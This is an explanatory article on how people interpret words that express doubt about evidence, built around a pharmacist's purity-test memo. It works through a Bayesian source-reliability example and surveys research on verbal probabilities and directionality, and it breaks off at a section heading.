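# Wording Doubt About Evidence So That Readers Understand It Alike

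## What a reader has to learn from a statement of doubt

Uncertainty communication is the practice of telling people how far they can trust a statement. The term also covers research on how people interpret what they are told. Doctors, weather forecasters, intelligence analysts and forensic scientists communicate uncertainty daily, mostly in words. They say that a tumour is "probably" benign, that rain is "likely", or that a footprint "supports" the prosecution's case. Psychologists have spent more than fifty years studying what people understand by such words. AI systems that converse in ordinary language now have to do this too. People often ask them about supplied evidence, meaning a document, image, data set or report that someone else has provided and that may be wrong, weak or forged.

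Doubt about evidence can easily be lost before it reaches the people who need to know about it. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the dossier on Iraqi weapons that the British government published in September 2002. The confidential assessments behind it included warnings about the limits of the intelligence, but the public version left these out or made them less clear. The Butler Review, the inquiry that followed, called this "a serious weakness".

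### A memo about a batch of medicine

Suppose a hospital pharmacist pastes a memo into an AI system. According to the memo, a batch of medicine failed a purity test. The pharmacist asks what to do, and the reply includes the sentence "I'm doubtful about this."

That sentence has at least four readings, each with a different next step. If the memo may be a forgery, the pharmacist should ring the laboratory named on the letterhead. If the memo is honest but its author may have made a mistake, such as copying the wrong batch number, the pharmacist should compare it with the laboratory's records. If the test was weak because it used too few tablets or a poor instrument, the batch needs a better test. And if the system means that the batch is probably fine, the pharmacist may feel free to dispense it. The reader can't tell which is meant, because "this" can refer to the memo, its author, the test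 or the medicine.

"Doubtful" is here a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a speaker's commitment to a statement, as "may" and "I think" also do. Some hedges, such as "likely" and "unlikely", are verbal probabilities, which stand for a degree of probability. They express a likelihood, which in everyday speech and in intelligence work means how probable it is that a claim is true or that an event will happen. Confidence is how well founded a judgment is, given the amount and quality of the evidence behind it. Two people might both put the chance of a bad batch at 30%, one from the records of 1,000 earlier batches from the same plant, 300 of them bad, and the other from a hunch. They agree on the likelihood, but only the person with the records has much reason to be confident. Under the directive that sets standards for American intelligence analysis, analysts are supposed to keep likelihood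 and confidence separate, though ordinary speakers often mix them ("I'm fairly confident it'll rain").

Psychologists and computer scientists use "confidence" in a different sense, to mean the probability that someone attaches to their own answer. They usually want to know how well calibrated that probability is, meaning how closely stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out true. If an assessor gives each of 100 batches a 30% chance of being bad, and about 30 of them are, the assessor is well calibrated at that level. A reader could still misunderstand this assessor, for example by taking "unlikely" to mean 5% when the assessor meant 30%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a study of language models, divides earlier work on the models in the same way, into research on how they interpret probability words and research on how reliably their expressed confidence tracks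 their accuracy.

### Doubt about the fact and doubt about the evidence

The most important distinction for the memo is between direct and indirect uncertainty. Direct uncertainty is about the fact itself, such as whether the batch is bad. Indirect uncertainty is about the quality of the knowledge behind any answer, such as whether the memo is genuine, whether its author was careful, and whether the test was any good. Van der Bles and colleagues, who introduced the terms, illustrate them with a criminal trial. The probability that the accused is guilty and the weight that a DNA match adds to the case are matters of direct uncertainty. Whether the forensic expert is competent or the sample is contaminated is a matter of indirect uncertainty. People can express direct uncertainty as a number, a range or a word. They usually express indirect uncertainty as a list of caveats or as a grade on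 an ordered scale, like the letter-and-number grades that intelligence services give to reports.

The same review lists what a communicator might convey about an uncertainty: its object, its source (the reason for the lack of knowledge), its level (direct or indirect) and its magnitude. A reader told only "I'm doubtful about this" doesn't learn any of these.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "Carcinogenic to humans", because the evidence of a link with cancer is about equally convincing for both. The category does not measure how large the danger is, and van der Bles and colleagues report that this has caused considerable public confusion. They also point out that the agency's label "probably carcinogenic" looks like a likelihood but is more a summary of the quality of the evidence.

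### The memo in numbers

Some invented figures show how far doubt about the memo and doubt about the batch can come apart. Before reading the memo, the pharmacist puts the chance of a bad batch at 30%. The memo has a 60% chance of being genuine, judging by its letterhead and its sender and leaving its content aside. A genuine memo will record a failure with probability 0.9 if the batch is bad and 0.1 if it is not, because purity tests make errors. A forged memo will record a failure with probability 0.5 either way, because the forger knows nothing about the batch. In 1,000 such cases, the expected numbers are these:

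| Memo | Batch | Cases | Memos recording a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Bad | 180 | 162 |
| Genuine | Good | 420 | 42 |
| Forged | Bad | 120 | 60 |
| Forged | Good | 280 | 140 |

The pharmacist is holding one of the 404 memos that record a failure. Of these, 222 concern a bad batch, so the chance of a bad batch has risen from 30% to about 55%. Of the same 404, 204 are genuine, so the chance that the memo is genuine has fallen from 60% to about 50%. It has fallen because a failure was the less expected result, recorded in 34% of genuine memos and 50% of forgeries. If the pharmacist had at first thought a bad batch more likely than not, the same memo would have become more credible.

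The usual measure of what a piece of evidence contributes is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. ("Likelihood" has its statistical meaning here, the probability of the evidence given the claim.) For the memo the two probabilities are

- if the batch is bad: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74
- if the batch is good: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26

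and the ratio is 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. The prior odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43; multiplied by 2.8 they come to 1.22, which is a probability of 55%. A reader who took the 0.74 for the chance of a bad batch would be making the mistake that lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence given the claim with the probability of the claim given the evidence.

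If the memo were certainly genuine, the ratio would be 9 and the chance of a bad batch 79%. If it were certainly a forgery, the ratio would be 1 and the chance would stay at 30%. The 55% is an average of 79% and 30%, weighted nearly equally. "Low confidence" here means that one call to the laboratory would move the 55% a long way, up or down, whereas a 55% based on years of records would hardly move. It is more useful to the pharmacist than either number alone to read "slightly more likely bad than not, but I can't tell whether the memo is genuine, so ring the laboratory before using the batch".

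The calculation adapts a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, which *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares with its main rival. In the original model, a reliable source is never wrong and an unreliable one answers at random, with a default 0.5 chance of a positive report. A single report then changes belief in both the claim and the source. The randomness represents the reader's ignorance of how an unreliable source arrives at its answer. The choice of 0.5 affects the results. If forgers always recorded a failure, perhaps to get a competitor's product withdrawn, the chance of a bad batch would be 47% and the chance that the memo is genuine would drop to 34%. Even then, a bad batch would be more likely given the memo than without it.

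Courts meet the same problem whenever evidence reaches them through a witness. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, handles it with a "lie factor", the probability of a false report divided by the probability of a correct one. In the pharmacist's example, the memo records a failure with probability 0.8 when the test did fail and 0.2 when it did not, so the factor is 0.25, and the likelihood ratio is (0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1)/(0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9), again about 2.8. This form of the formula makes it easy to see that even a flawless test could not raise the ratio above 1/0.25, or 4, which would put the chance of a bad batch at 63%. To get beyond that, the pharmacist needs evidence that the memo is genuine.

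### Doubting the document is not denying the claim

Given these figures, a reader can reasonably think both that the memo is as likely forged as not and that the batch is more likely bad than good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits John Pollock with distinguishing a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe the opposite of a conclusion, from an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt that the usual link between premises and conclusion holds in a particular case. Someone who sees a red wall and then learns that all the light in the room is red has lost a reason to think the wall is red, but has gained no reason to think it is another colour. Signs of forgery undercut the memo in the same way, whereas a clean result from a second laboratory would rebut it by giving the reader a reason to think the batch is good.

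Models of legal argument treat witnesses similarly. In *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (2019), testimony from a discredited source has little or no effect on belief in the hypothesis. Doubt about the test has a similar effect. A memo that is certainly genuine but reports a poor test, one that fails 60% of bad batches and 40% of good ones, would raise the chance of a bad batch only from 30% to 39%. A memo could push the chance below 30% only if its source's statements were false more often than chance would make them. Even if forged memos stated the opposite of the truth nine times in ten, a memo with a 60% chance of being genuine would still raise the figure to 37%.

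In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), 99 people rated how convincing various claims were from 0 to 10, then rated them again after learning who had made them. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, and the speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. On average, reliable speakers raised the ratings by 1.84 points and unreliable speakers lowered them by 0.72. In a repeat with 79 other people, unreliable speakers lowered them by 1.73. Participants apparently took an unreliable speaker's assertion as evidence against the claim.

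This finding is a warning to anyone who writes "the source is doubtful" and expects the reader's view of the claim to stay the same. It is not conclusive, because the scale measured how convincing a claim was, which could fall without any change in how probable people thought it, and because a drug addict who recommends valium has an obvious motive. But readers can also make the same error for another reason. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) covers cases in which weak evidence for a conclusion reduces belief in it. In its account, a listener who expects a persuader to present the best evidence available will infer from a weak argument that there is nothing better.

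People also revise their view of a source based on what it tells them, as the calculation requires, though the evidence for this is less consistent. In both experiments by Collins and colleagues, expected claims raised the speaker's perceived reliability. Unexpected claims clearly lowered it in one experiment, by 1.12 points, but in the repeat the drop was 0.2 points and could have been due to chance. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for Bovens and Hartmann's account of how people revise their judgment of a source's reliability.

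### Measuring whether readers understand alike

Researchers typically test a phrase by asking people what number it stands for. The average answer shows where the phrase sits on the scale from 0 to 100%, but not how much readers differ. An average of 30% for "unlikely" may come from readers who all answer about 30%, or from a group in which half answer 10% and half 50%. Researchers therefore also need a measure of spread between readers, such as the standard deviation or the width of the band that holds the middle half of the answers. A writer with a single reader should care more about the spread than about the average, because that reader's interpretation could fall anywhere within it.

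Stability means that one person gives the same answer on another day. Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten (1989) concluded that individuals are fairly consistent in the numbers they give to phrases but differ a good deal from one another. They based this on the few studies that could separate the two kinds of variation. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes an experiment with a conflicting result, in which people repeatedly chose phrases to describe wheels of chance. In about half of the cases, the variation within one person exceeded the variation between people. The results may conflict because turning a phrase into a number is a different task from finding a phrase for a picture.

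A reader who interprets a phrase the same way every time can still find it vague. When researchers asked for the lowest and highest probability that a phrase could cover, the typical range was about 10 percentage points wide for "almost certain" and over 50 for "possible". A membership function gives more detail by showing how well, in one person's judgment, a phrase fits each probability from 0 to 1.

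Readers may all agree with one another about what a statement means and still be wrong about what the writer meant. Some experiments compare the reader's number with the one the writer had in mind. Wallsten and Budescu cite two in which readers generally placed forecasts closer to 50% than the writers had intended. Other experiments use a translation table, a published list that assigns a numerical range to each verbal probability. They count how many readers' best estimates fall inside the listed range, or calculate how far the reader's range overlaps with it.

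The formula used to compare a reader's range with the official one affects the result. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, take the American intelligence table, where "likely" means 55–80%, and a reader who understands it as 60–75%. One formula divides the overlap by the total span of the two ranges, which gives this reader 15/25, or 60%. A second reader who answers 50–90%, which extends past the official range at both ends, scores slightly higher, at 25/40, or 62.5%. Mandel and Irwin prefer to divide the overlap by the width of the reader's own range, which gives the first reader 100% and the second 62.5%. Their score is fairer for this purpose, because an analyst who writes "likely" means that the probability lies somewhere within the official range and need not mean all of it.

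All these measures assume that writer and reader have the same question in mind. If an AI system means that the memo is doubtful and the pharmacist thinks it means the batch, both may give the same number, say 50%, as the probability of different things. Researchers can detect this only by asking readers separately how likely the batch is to be bad and how likely the memo is to be genuine.

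## Surveys of what probability words mean to people

Researchers can ask people what number a phrase stands for, what range it covers, or which phrases suit a given probability. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz used all three methods on 18 phrases in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989), and the results agreed closely. For the third method, they presented probabilities in steps of 5%, which yields much the same information as a membership function. Some researchers show two phrases and ask which conveys the higher probability, so that people can rank phrases without assigning numbers. Others place the phrase in a sentence to see whether the subject matter changes how people read it.

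### "Serious possibility" in 1951

Interest in what probability words mean to people goes back to a misunderstanding in March 1951, when the American intelligence agencies issued an estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. It concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped to run the Office of National Estimates, what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was surprised, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

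Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates what odds they had meant by the wording they approved. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, his 1964 essay on the episode, Kent recalls being more shaken that the members had misunderstood one another than that readers had misunderstood them. The estimate was the twenty-ninth in a series, and he wondered whether the members had only seemed to agree for five months.

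This is one man's memory of informal conversations thirteen years earlier, and he doesn't say how many colleagues he asked. It also doesn't isolate the meaning of the phrase, because the Board members may have disagreed about Yugoslavia as well as about what the phrase meant. A vague phrase would have let each of them sign the same sentence with a different forecast in mind. Surveying people about phrases on their own, without a forecast attached, removes disagreement about the events themselves.

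Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Maxwell Foster, tried to fix the vocabulary. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, then gave up because neither the intelligence nor the reader's ear could support such fine distinctions. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had five grades:

- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
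- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

Kent never got the table printed in the estimates. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought it gave language a false precision. The table is an ancestor of the official translation tables that intelligence services use now.

*Perception of Probability Words*, a web page that presents a survey of 123 people, also describes an earlier test in which 23 NATO officers read sentences that were identical except for the probability phrase. According to Barclay, whose account the page quotes, the officers were plainly not using Kent's scale, "even though they were familiar with it".

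Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's essay, reported a proper survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. For each of 41 expressions, they chose a percentage in steps of ten or marked "Not Applicable" if they thought no number would do. Wark counted a phrase as having a consensus if at least 70% of respondents came within 10 points of the most common answer. Among the analysts, 90% did so for "probably" and 83% for "likely", but only 49% for "serious possibility". The analysts' answers for "serious possibility" formed two separate peaks, and the main body of responses ran from 25% to 95%.

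Policy officers tended to give lower numbers than analysts for the same words. The most common answer for "highly likely" was 90% among analysts and 80% among policy officers. If that difference is real, readers of intelligence reports systematically infer less certainty than the writers intend. But Wark ran the survey informally and could not rule out that people in the same office had compared answers.

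### What stays the same from survey to survey

Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, asked 188 people about 41 words and phrases and found the answers reasonably consistent. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, tabulated average answers for 52 expressions from 20 such studies, whose respondents were mainly students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies, despite differences in the instructions, the wording of the questions and the context. The averages had also held steady over 20 years, and translation into other languages had only mild effects.

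Mosteller and Youtz also found a rule of thumb for modifiers. Adding "very" roughly halves the distance between a phrase's average and the nearer end of the scale. Adding a negative such as "un-" also roughly halves the distance, but moves the phrase to the opposite end. If "likely" averages 72%, which is 28 points from 100%, "very likely" should average about 86% and "unlikely" about 14%.

This can be checked against the largest public data set, the results of an online quiz, which the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski released in 2026 as *CAPphrase*. Each participant first compared ten pairs of phrases, one of them a repeat to test consistency, and then gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases in random order. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated averages and spreads from the raw answers of all 5,174 participants. The table gives ten of the phrases, with the answers Wark's analysts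 gave for the same or nearly the same words six decades earlier.

| Phrase in the 2026 quiz | Mean | Standard deviation (points) | Middle 80% of answers | Wark's analysts: commonest answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 94% | 5.8 | 90–99% | 90% | 99% |
| Highly likely | 85% | 10.9 | 75–95% | 90% | 80% |
| Likely | 73% | 10.3 | 60–85% | 70% | 83% |
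| Probable | 71% | 12.0 | 60–85% | 75% ("probably") | 90% |
| Better than even | 58% | 6.8 | 51–65% | 60% | 78% |
| Realistic possibility | 57% | 20.5 | 25–80% | – | – |
| May happen | 42% | 17.0 | 20–60% | 50% ("may") | 73% |
| Might happen | 40% | 17.7 | 15–60% | 50% ("might") | 66% |
| Unlikely | 19% | 11.3 | 5–30% | 20% | 80% |
| Highly unlikely | 9% | 12.4 | 1–20% | – | – |

The two groups have little in common, yet their figures for each of "likely", "better than even" and "unlikely" are within three points of each other. The rule of thumb also fits the quiz results well. From the average for "likely", it predicts 86% for "highly likely", and the actual average was 85%. From "unlikely", it predicts 9.5% for "highly unlikely", and the average was 9.2%. From "probable", it predicts 14% for "improbable", and the average was 13%. It is less accurate for "unlikely", where it predicts 14%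 and the average was 19%.

The table's standard deviation for "highly unlikely" is misleading. It is larger than the one for "unlikely", though the middle 80% of answers lie closer together. Kucharski mentions that a few people may have misread the phrase as "highly likely", and he removed such outliers before his own analysis. If the standard deviation were otherwise 8 points, one person in a hundred answering 90% by mistake would raise it to more than 11.

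People agree more on the order of probability phrases than on the numbers they give them. In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, Kong, Barnett and Mosteller asked doctors, medical students and other medical professionals to put percentages on 12 expressions. The three groups' medians were almost the same. Respondents in an earlier study had ranked seven of these expressions in the same order but put different numbers on them. A survey of British, Greek and Malaysian respondents showed the same pattern for 23 expressions, with larger differences in the numbers.

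The most recent synthesis, *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022), gives more reason for caution about the averages. It combined 21 studies published between 1967 and 2018 and examined the 35 phrases that at least four of them had tested. For 29 of the phrases, the averages differed between studies by much more than chance would explain. The other six, including "remote" and "somewhat doubtful", each appeared in only four studies, so the test had little power to detect differences. These results conflict less with Mosteller and Youtz than they seem to. The median study had 70 participants, and a study of that size estimates an average to within about three points if the standard deviation is 12. A difference of five or six points between two studies can therefore be statistically clear and still be "modest".

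The studies disagree most visibly at the bottom of the scale. "Impossible" averages 1% in Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis and 7% in Vogel and colleagues'. Respondents can't answer below 0%, so anyone who misreads the word or uses it loosely can only raise the average.

### How far apart two readers are

In Kucharski's data, the average answer for "likely" is accurate to about 0.3 percentage points for the people who took the quiz, but at least one in ten of them answered 60% or less, and at least one in ten answered 85% or more. Students in the study by Reagan and colleagues gave "likely" values from 50% to 95%.

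Multiplying the standard deviation by the square root of two gives the typical gap between two randomly chosen readers, measured as a root-mean-square difference. The gap is about 15 points for "likely", about 29 for "realistic possibility", and about 5 for "about even", the phrase with the least spread in the quiz.

Knowing who the reader is helps little in predicting how they will interpret a probability phrase. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that Americans gave estimates about 1.03 times as high as British participants did for the same phrase, a difference of two percentage points for "likely". People aged 55 to 64 gave estimates about 0.97 times those of people aged 35 to 44. With thousands of participants, such differences easily reach statistical significance, and Kucharski doubts that they matter in practice. There was also some trend with education.

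Andrew and Michael Mauboussin surveyed 1,700 people for the *Harvard Business Review*. They found that women tended to give higher numbers than men to ambiguous phrases such as "maybe", "possibly" and "might happen", but found no meaningful difference between age groups. The Youth Times reprinted their article as *If You Say Something Is “Likely,” How Likely Do People Think It* (2018).

Readers whose first language is not English may interpret probability words differently, which is a particular concern in organisations such as NATO. The Mauboussins found no meaningful difference between native and non-native speakers, except on the American sporting idiom "slam dunk". *No evidence of risk aversion or foreign language effects in incentivized verbal probability gambles* offers a stricter test, because the same 229 proficient Polish–English bilinguals put numbers on 29 expressions in both languages.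 Thirteen expressions showed differences, all small and not all in the same direction. These results are reassuring about fluent speakers, but there is little evidence about weaker ones, since only 40 of Kucharski's participants described themselves as not fluent. Nationality may also affect the numbers even where fluency does not, as the contrast between British, Greek and Malaysian respondents suggests. Researchers have since collected ratings of hedges that language models wrote in seven languages.

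People who disagree about what a word means may still use their own vocabularies consistently. Dhami and Wallsten, whose work Vogel and colleagues summarise, therefore proposed matching phrases by rank. If one person's third-strongest phrase is "likely" and another's is "a good chance", the two phrases probably mean about the same. The method is promising for colleagues who work together for years, but a reader who sees one sentence from a stranger doesn't know how that stranger ranks phrases.

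### Writers don't expect the spread

Differing interpretations of probability phrases would do less harm if writers allowed for them, but two studies found that doctors and auditors don't allow for them enough. Brun and Teigen (1988) asked each doctor for a range that would contain 90% of other doctors' interpretations of a phrase, then compared the ranges with the interpretations those doctors had given. Averaged over 14 phrases, the ranges contained less than 65% of the interpretations. Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1994) repeated the exercise with auditors and 23 phrases, and found that ranges meant to cover 90% of interpretations covered 56%.

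These shortfalls are large. If the readings followed a bell curve and each doctor's range had the right centre, a range that covers 65% of them would be 57% as wide as one that covers 90%. The auditors' ranges would be slightly less than half as wide as they should have been. But some of the error probably comes from ranges with the wrong centre. A doctor who takes "likely" to mean 90% may centre the range there, and it would then miss most colleagues' readings even if it were the proper width.

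Both groups were judging members of their own profession, whose usage they hear every day. There is no obvious reason to expect them to guess better how patients or clients read the same words. Ordinary conversation rarely corrects the mistake, because listeners who misread a phrase have no reason to ask what the speaker meant. Kent's Board discovered its disagreement only because someone outside it asked for the odds.

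### Why "possible" divides readers

Mosteller and Youtz found that averages are stable, but they named "possible" as an exception because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, gives the word a range of 17% to 89% and an average of 42%, based on Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis and one other source.

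Kent had already given most of the explanation. In its strict sense, "possible" means only that something is neither certain nor ruled out. He wrote that a ten-horse race has ten possible winners, including the horse with three legs. In everyday speech the word often means a fairly low probability, perhaps 20%, 30% or 40%, as in the descending series "certain, probable, possible". "Remotely possible" lowers the probability, while "serious possibility" and "highly possible" raise it by an unspecified amount. Photo-interpreters, who identified objects in reconnaissance pictures, had their own convention. They used "possible" when one identification was more likely than the others, which Kent would have called "probable".

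These senses are hard to tell apart in a survey. Someone who takes "possible" in its strict sense has no particular number in mind and may choose 50%, the middle of the scale. Wark's method made the problem worse because he recorded the average when a respondent marked several adjacent figures. Kent's range for "possible", 10 to 90, would have been recorded as 50. The most common answer for "possibly" was 50%, though only 53% of the analysts came within 10 points of it. Some of those analysts presumably meant an even chance, and others meant that they couldn't say.

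Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, asked people which of several outcomes they associated with a phrase, instead of asking for its probability. As the title indicates, "possible" goes with the top of the range. For example, a student's best conceivable mark is a "possible" mark, however rarely anyone gets it. A speaker who uses the word this way is indicating a limit, so a listener who converts it into a probability infers something the speaker did not say.

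Of the 19 phrases in Kucharski's quiz, the four with the widest spread of answers were all similar in meaning to "possible", which the quiz did not include by itself. "Could happen", "may happen" and "might happen" all averaged about 40%, and when participants had to choose whether "could" or "might" conveyed the higher probability, they split almost evenly. "Realistic possibility" had the widest spread, with the middle 80% of answers covering 55 percentage points. The median answer was 60%, although British intelligence officially defines the phrase as a 40–50% chance.

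Kent proposed using "possible" only when the writer can't estimate the odds, and never attaching an adjective to it. That would help if readers knew the convention, but most don't. In the pharmacist's case, "it is possible that the memo is forged" could be a routine disclaimer that applies to any memo, or a warning that something about this one looks wrong. "I can't rule out a forgery, but I see no sign of one" conveys the first meaning and is much less likely to be read as the second.

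### "Unlikely" is not the mirror image of "likely"

In the surveys, the average probabilities people gave for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to less than 100%, so the words are not exact opposites. Lichtenstein and Newman found 79% for "quite likely" and 11% for "quite unlikely", a total of 90%. In Kucharski's quiz, "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 92%, and "probable" and "improbable" to 85%. Reagan and colleagues also reported that the positive expression was closer to 50% than its negative partner, except in phrases with the word "chance".

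Whether people's answers also vary more for negative words than for positive ones depends on how variation is measured. In percentage points, there is hardly any difference. The standard deviation in the quiz was 11.3 for "unlikely" and 10.3 for "likely", and it was slightly smaller for "improbable" than for "probable". The middle 80% of answers covered 25 points for both "likely" and "unlikely". Wark's analysts agreed almost as well on "unlikely" as on "likely".

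The ranges for "likely" (60% to 85%) and "unlikely" (5% to 30%) both span 25 percentage points, but the range for "unlikely" is wider when measured in odds. "Likely" runs from 1.5 to 1 up to 5.7 to 1, a factor of just under four, while "unlikely" runs from 1 to 19 up to 3 to 7, a factor of eight. "Improbable", at 1% to 30%, covers a factor of more than 40. Negative words have wider ranges in odds because they lie nearer to 0%, where a few percentage points are a larger share of the total risk.

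For many decisions, the odds are the better measure. Suppose the pharmacist would withdraw any batch with more than a 10% chance of being bad. If told that a batch is "likely" to be bad, the pharmacist will withdraw it whether they take the word to mean 60% or 85%. If told that it is "unlikely" to be bad, they will dispense the medicine if they take the word to mean 5%, but not if they take it to mean 30%. Kent noticed a related problem for writers. His table lists "improbable" and "unlikely" under "probably not", at about 30%, but he warned in a footnote that for an important danger these words would probably sound more negative than the writer intended. They averaged 13% and 19% in the quiz, which supports his warning. Directionality may be part of the reason, since a negative word also draws attention to the event not happening.

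### Phrases in sentences, and words for doubtful reports

Nearly all of these numbers come from phrases presented without context. Ten of the 21 studies that Vogel and colleagues combined used a neutral setting, and most of the participants were students. Only one study asked patients. Kucharski's participants chose to take a quiz about probability words, and 84% of those who answered the question about their first language said it was English. Thimons adds that they were highly educated and may come across such words in their work. A general audience's interpretations could well vary more.

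Wark tested the effect of context by putting some of his expressions into sentences from real intelligence documents, with the names changed. The most common answers stayed within 10 points of those for the bare phrases. He used only one sentence for each expression, so this is weak evidence that context has little effect, but it fits Mosteller and Youtz's finding that context has mild effects on averages. Other experiments have found that context matters. Ulmer and colleagues cite work in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was common. Readers of a real sentence usually know something about its subject, and apparently combine that knowledge with the word.

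The surveys mostly concern events, which is a more serious gap for anyone who has to comment on supplied evidence. Respondents say what probability they attach to "likely" or "might happen", but hardly ever what they understand by a statement that a document is questionable. Wark's questionnaire is a partial exception because it contained several words that point to the evidence behind a claim, but agreement on them was poor. The share of analysts within 10 points of the most common answer was 58% for "apparently", "evidently" and "suggests", and 51% for "indicates that". It was 38% for "allegedly", in the sentence "Cuba has allegedly bought ...", and 35% for "reportedly", which at least a fifth of respondents said no number could express.

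Kent thought such words evasive. Readers can't tell to whom something "appears" to be so, or how strongly the evidence "suggests" it. He wrote that "reportedly" by itself "carries no evaluative weight whatsoever", because the reports he received ranged from almost certainly true to almost certainly nonsense.

Agreement may also be low because readers start with different beliefs, even when the word itself isn't vague. A word such as "reportedly" means that some evidence exists, and the probability a reader ends up with depends partly on what they believed before. If two readers both judge that the pharmacist's memo multiplies the odds of a bad batch by 2.8, but one started at 30% and the other at 60%, they end at 55% and 81%. Asked what number "reportedly bad" stands for, they would give answers 26 points apart despite understanding the word identically.

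## Experiments on what a hedge implies beyond a probability

Two phrases that stand for the same number can still lead readers to opposite decisions. Teigen and Brun (1999) told people about a migraine patient who was considering a new and controversial treatment, and asked whether she should try it. Nearly everyone said yes when the treatment had "some possibility" of helping, but only a third did when it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help. Both phrases correspond to a probability of roughly 30–35%. In a third group, which saw only a number, 58% favoured the treatment. Surveys that record the average number for each phrase would have missed the difference between the two phrases.

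### Directionality

The two phrases differ in directionality, that is, in whether they draw attention to something being so or not being so. "Some possibility", "a chance" and "likely" are positive, and "uncertain", "doubtful" and "unlikely" are negative. Directionality doesn't depend on whether the outcome is welcome. "A high risk of death" is positive because it draws attention to the death happening.

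Teigen and Brun identify a phrase's direction by having people finish a sentence. People complete "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because ..." with reasons for a rise, such as growing demand, and "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because ..." with reasons against one, such as newly opened oilfields. People who disagree about the number a phrase stands for usually agree about its direction.

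Teigen (2025), in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, recalls an early experiment that separated the direction of a phrase from the probability it suggests. One economic forecaster said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and another said this was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of one group thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. A second group learned that the price did reach $20, and two-thirds of them thought the first forecaster had been more right. People apparently gave more credit to the forecaster whose phrase pointed towards the outcome, even though the phrase suggested a lower probability.

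A small change in grammar can reverse a phrase's direction. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, gave 301 British residents statements about climate events that used one of four phrases. In one task, participants completed a sentence about a flood by choosing whether the reason was that the area was close to the river or far from it. In another, a scientist in a televised discussion used one of the phrases about a 3°C rise in temperature, and participants judged whether the scientist agreed with the other speakers.

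| Phrase | Average probability | Chose the reason against a flood | Thought the scientist disagreed with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely | 19% | 91% | 53% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 35% |
| There is a small probability | 15% | 43% | 26% |
| There is a small possibility | 15% | 21% | 22% |

The averages are within four points of each other, and the differences could be due to chance. The reasons participants chose were very different. "Small probability" was the only phrase that divided participants almost evenly.

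Low numbers are ambiguous too. Teigen and Brun (2000) found that when people completed a sentence about a 30% chance of success, they gave reasons for success about as often as reasons against it. This may be why the group that saw only a number was divided over Marianne's treatment.

If these results from experiments on treatments, floods and oil prices carry over to documents, "there is some chance this memo is genuine" would encourage the pharmacist to rely on the memo, and "it is doubtful whether this memo is genuine" would discourage the pharmacist from doing so, even if both meant 25%. The writer also chooses which event to name. "There is some chance this memo is forged" also has a positive direction, but it draws attention to the possibility of forgery.

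Directionality also affects how people combine two opinions. *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022) describes an experiment by Mislavsky and Gaertig in which two advisers both put the chance of a share rising at 60–69%. Most listeners also settled on 60–69%. When both advisers called the rise "rather likely", listeners tended to conclude that it was "quite likely". Negative phrases have the opposite effect, so when two advisers both say "not completely certain", people think the chance is lower than either adviser alone would suggest. Moving up or down can be reasonable, because two advisers with independent information tell a listener more than one does. But "not completely certain" usually means a probability above 50%, and two independent forecasts above 50% are normally a reason to go higher. A pharmacist who shows the memo to two AI systems, and reads twice that it is "not completely certain"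 to be genuine, might make the same error of lowering the estimate.

### "Unlikely" as a sign of dispute or weak evidence

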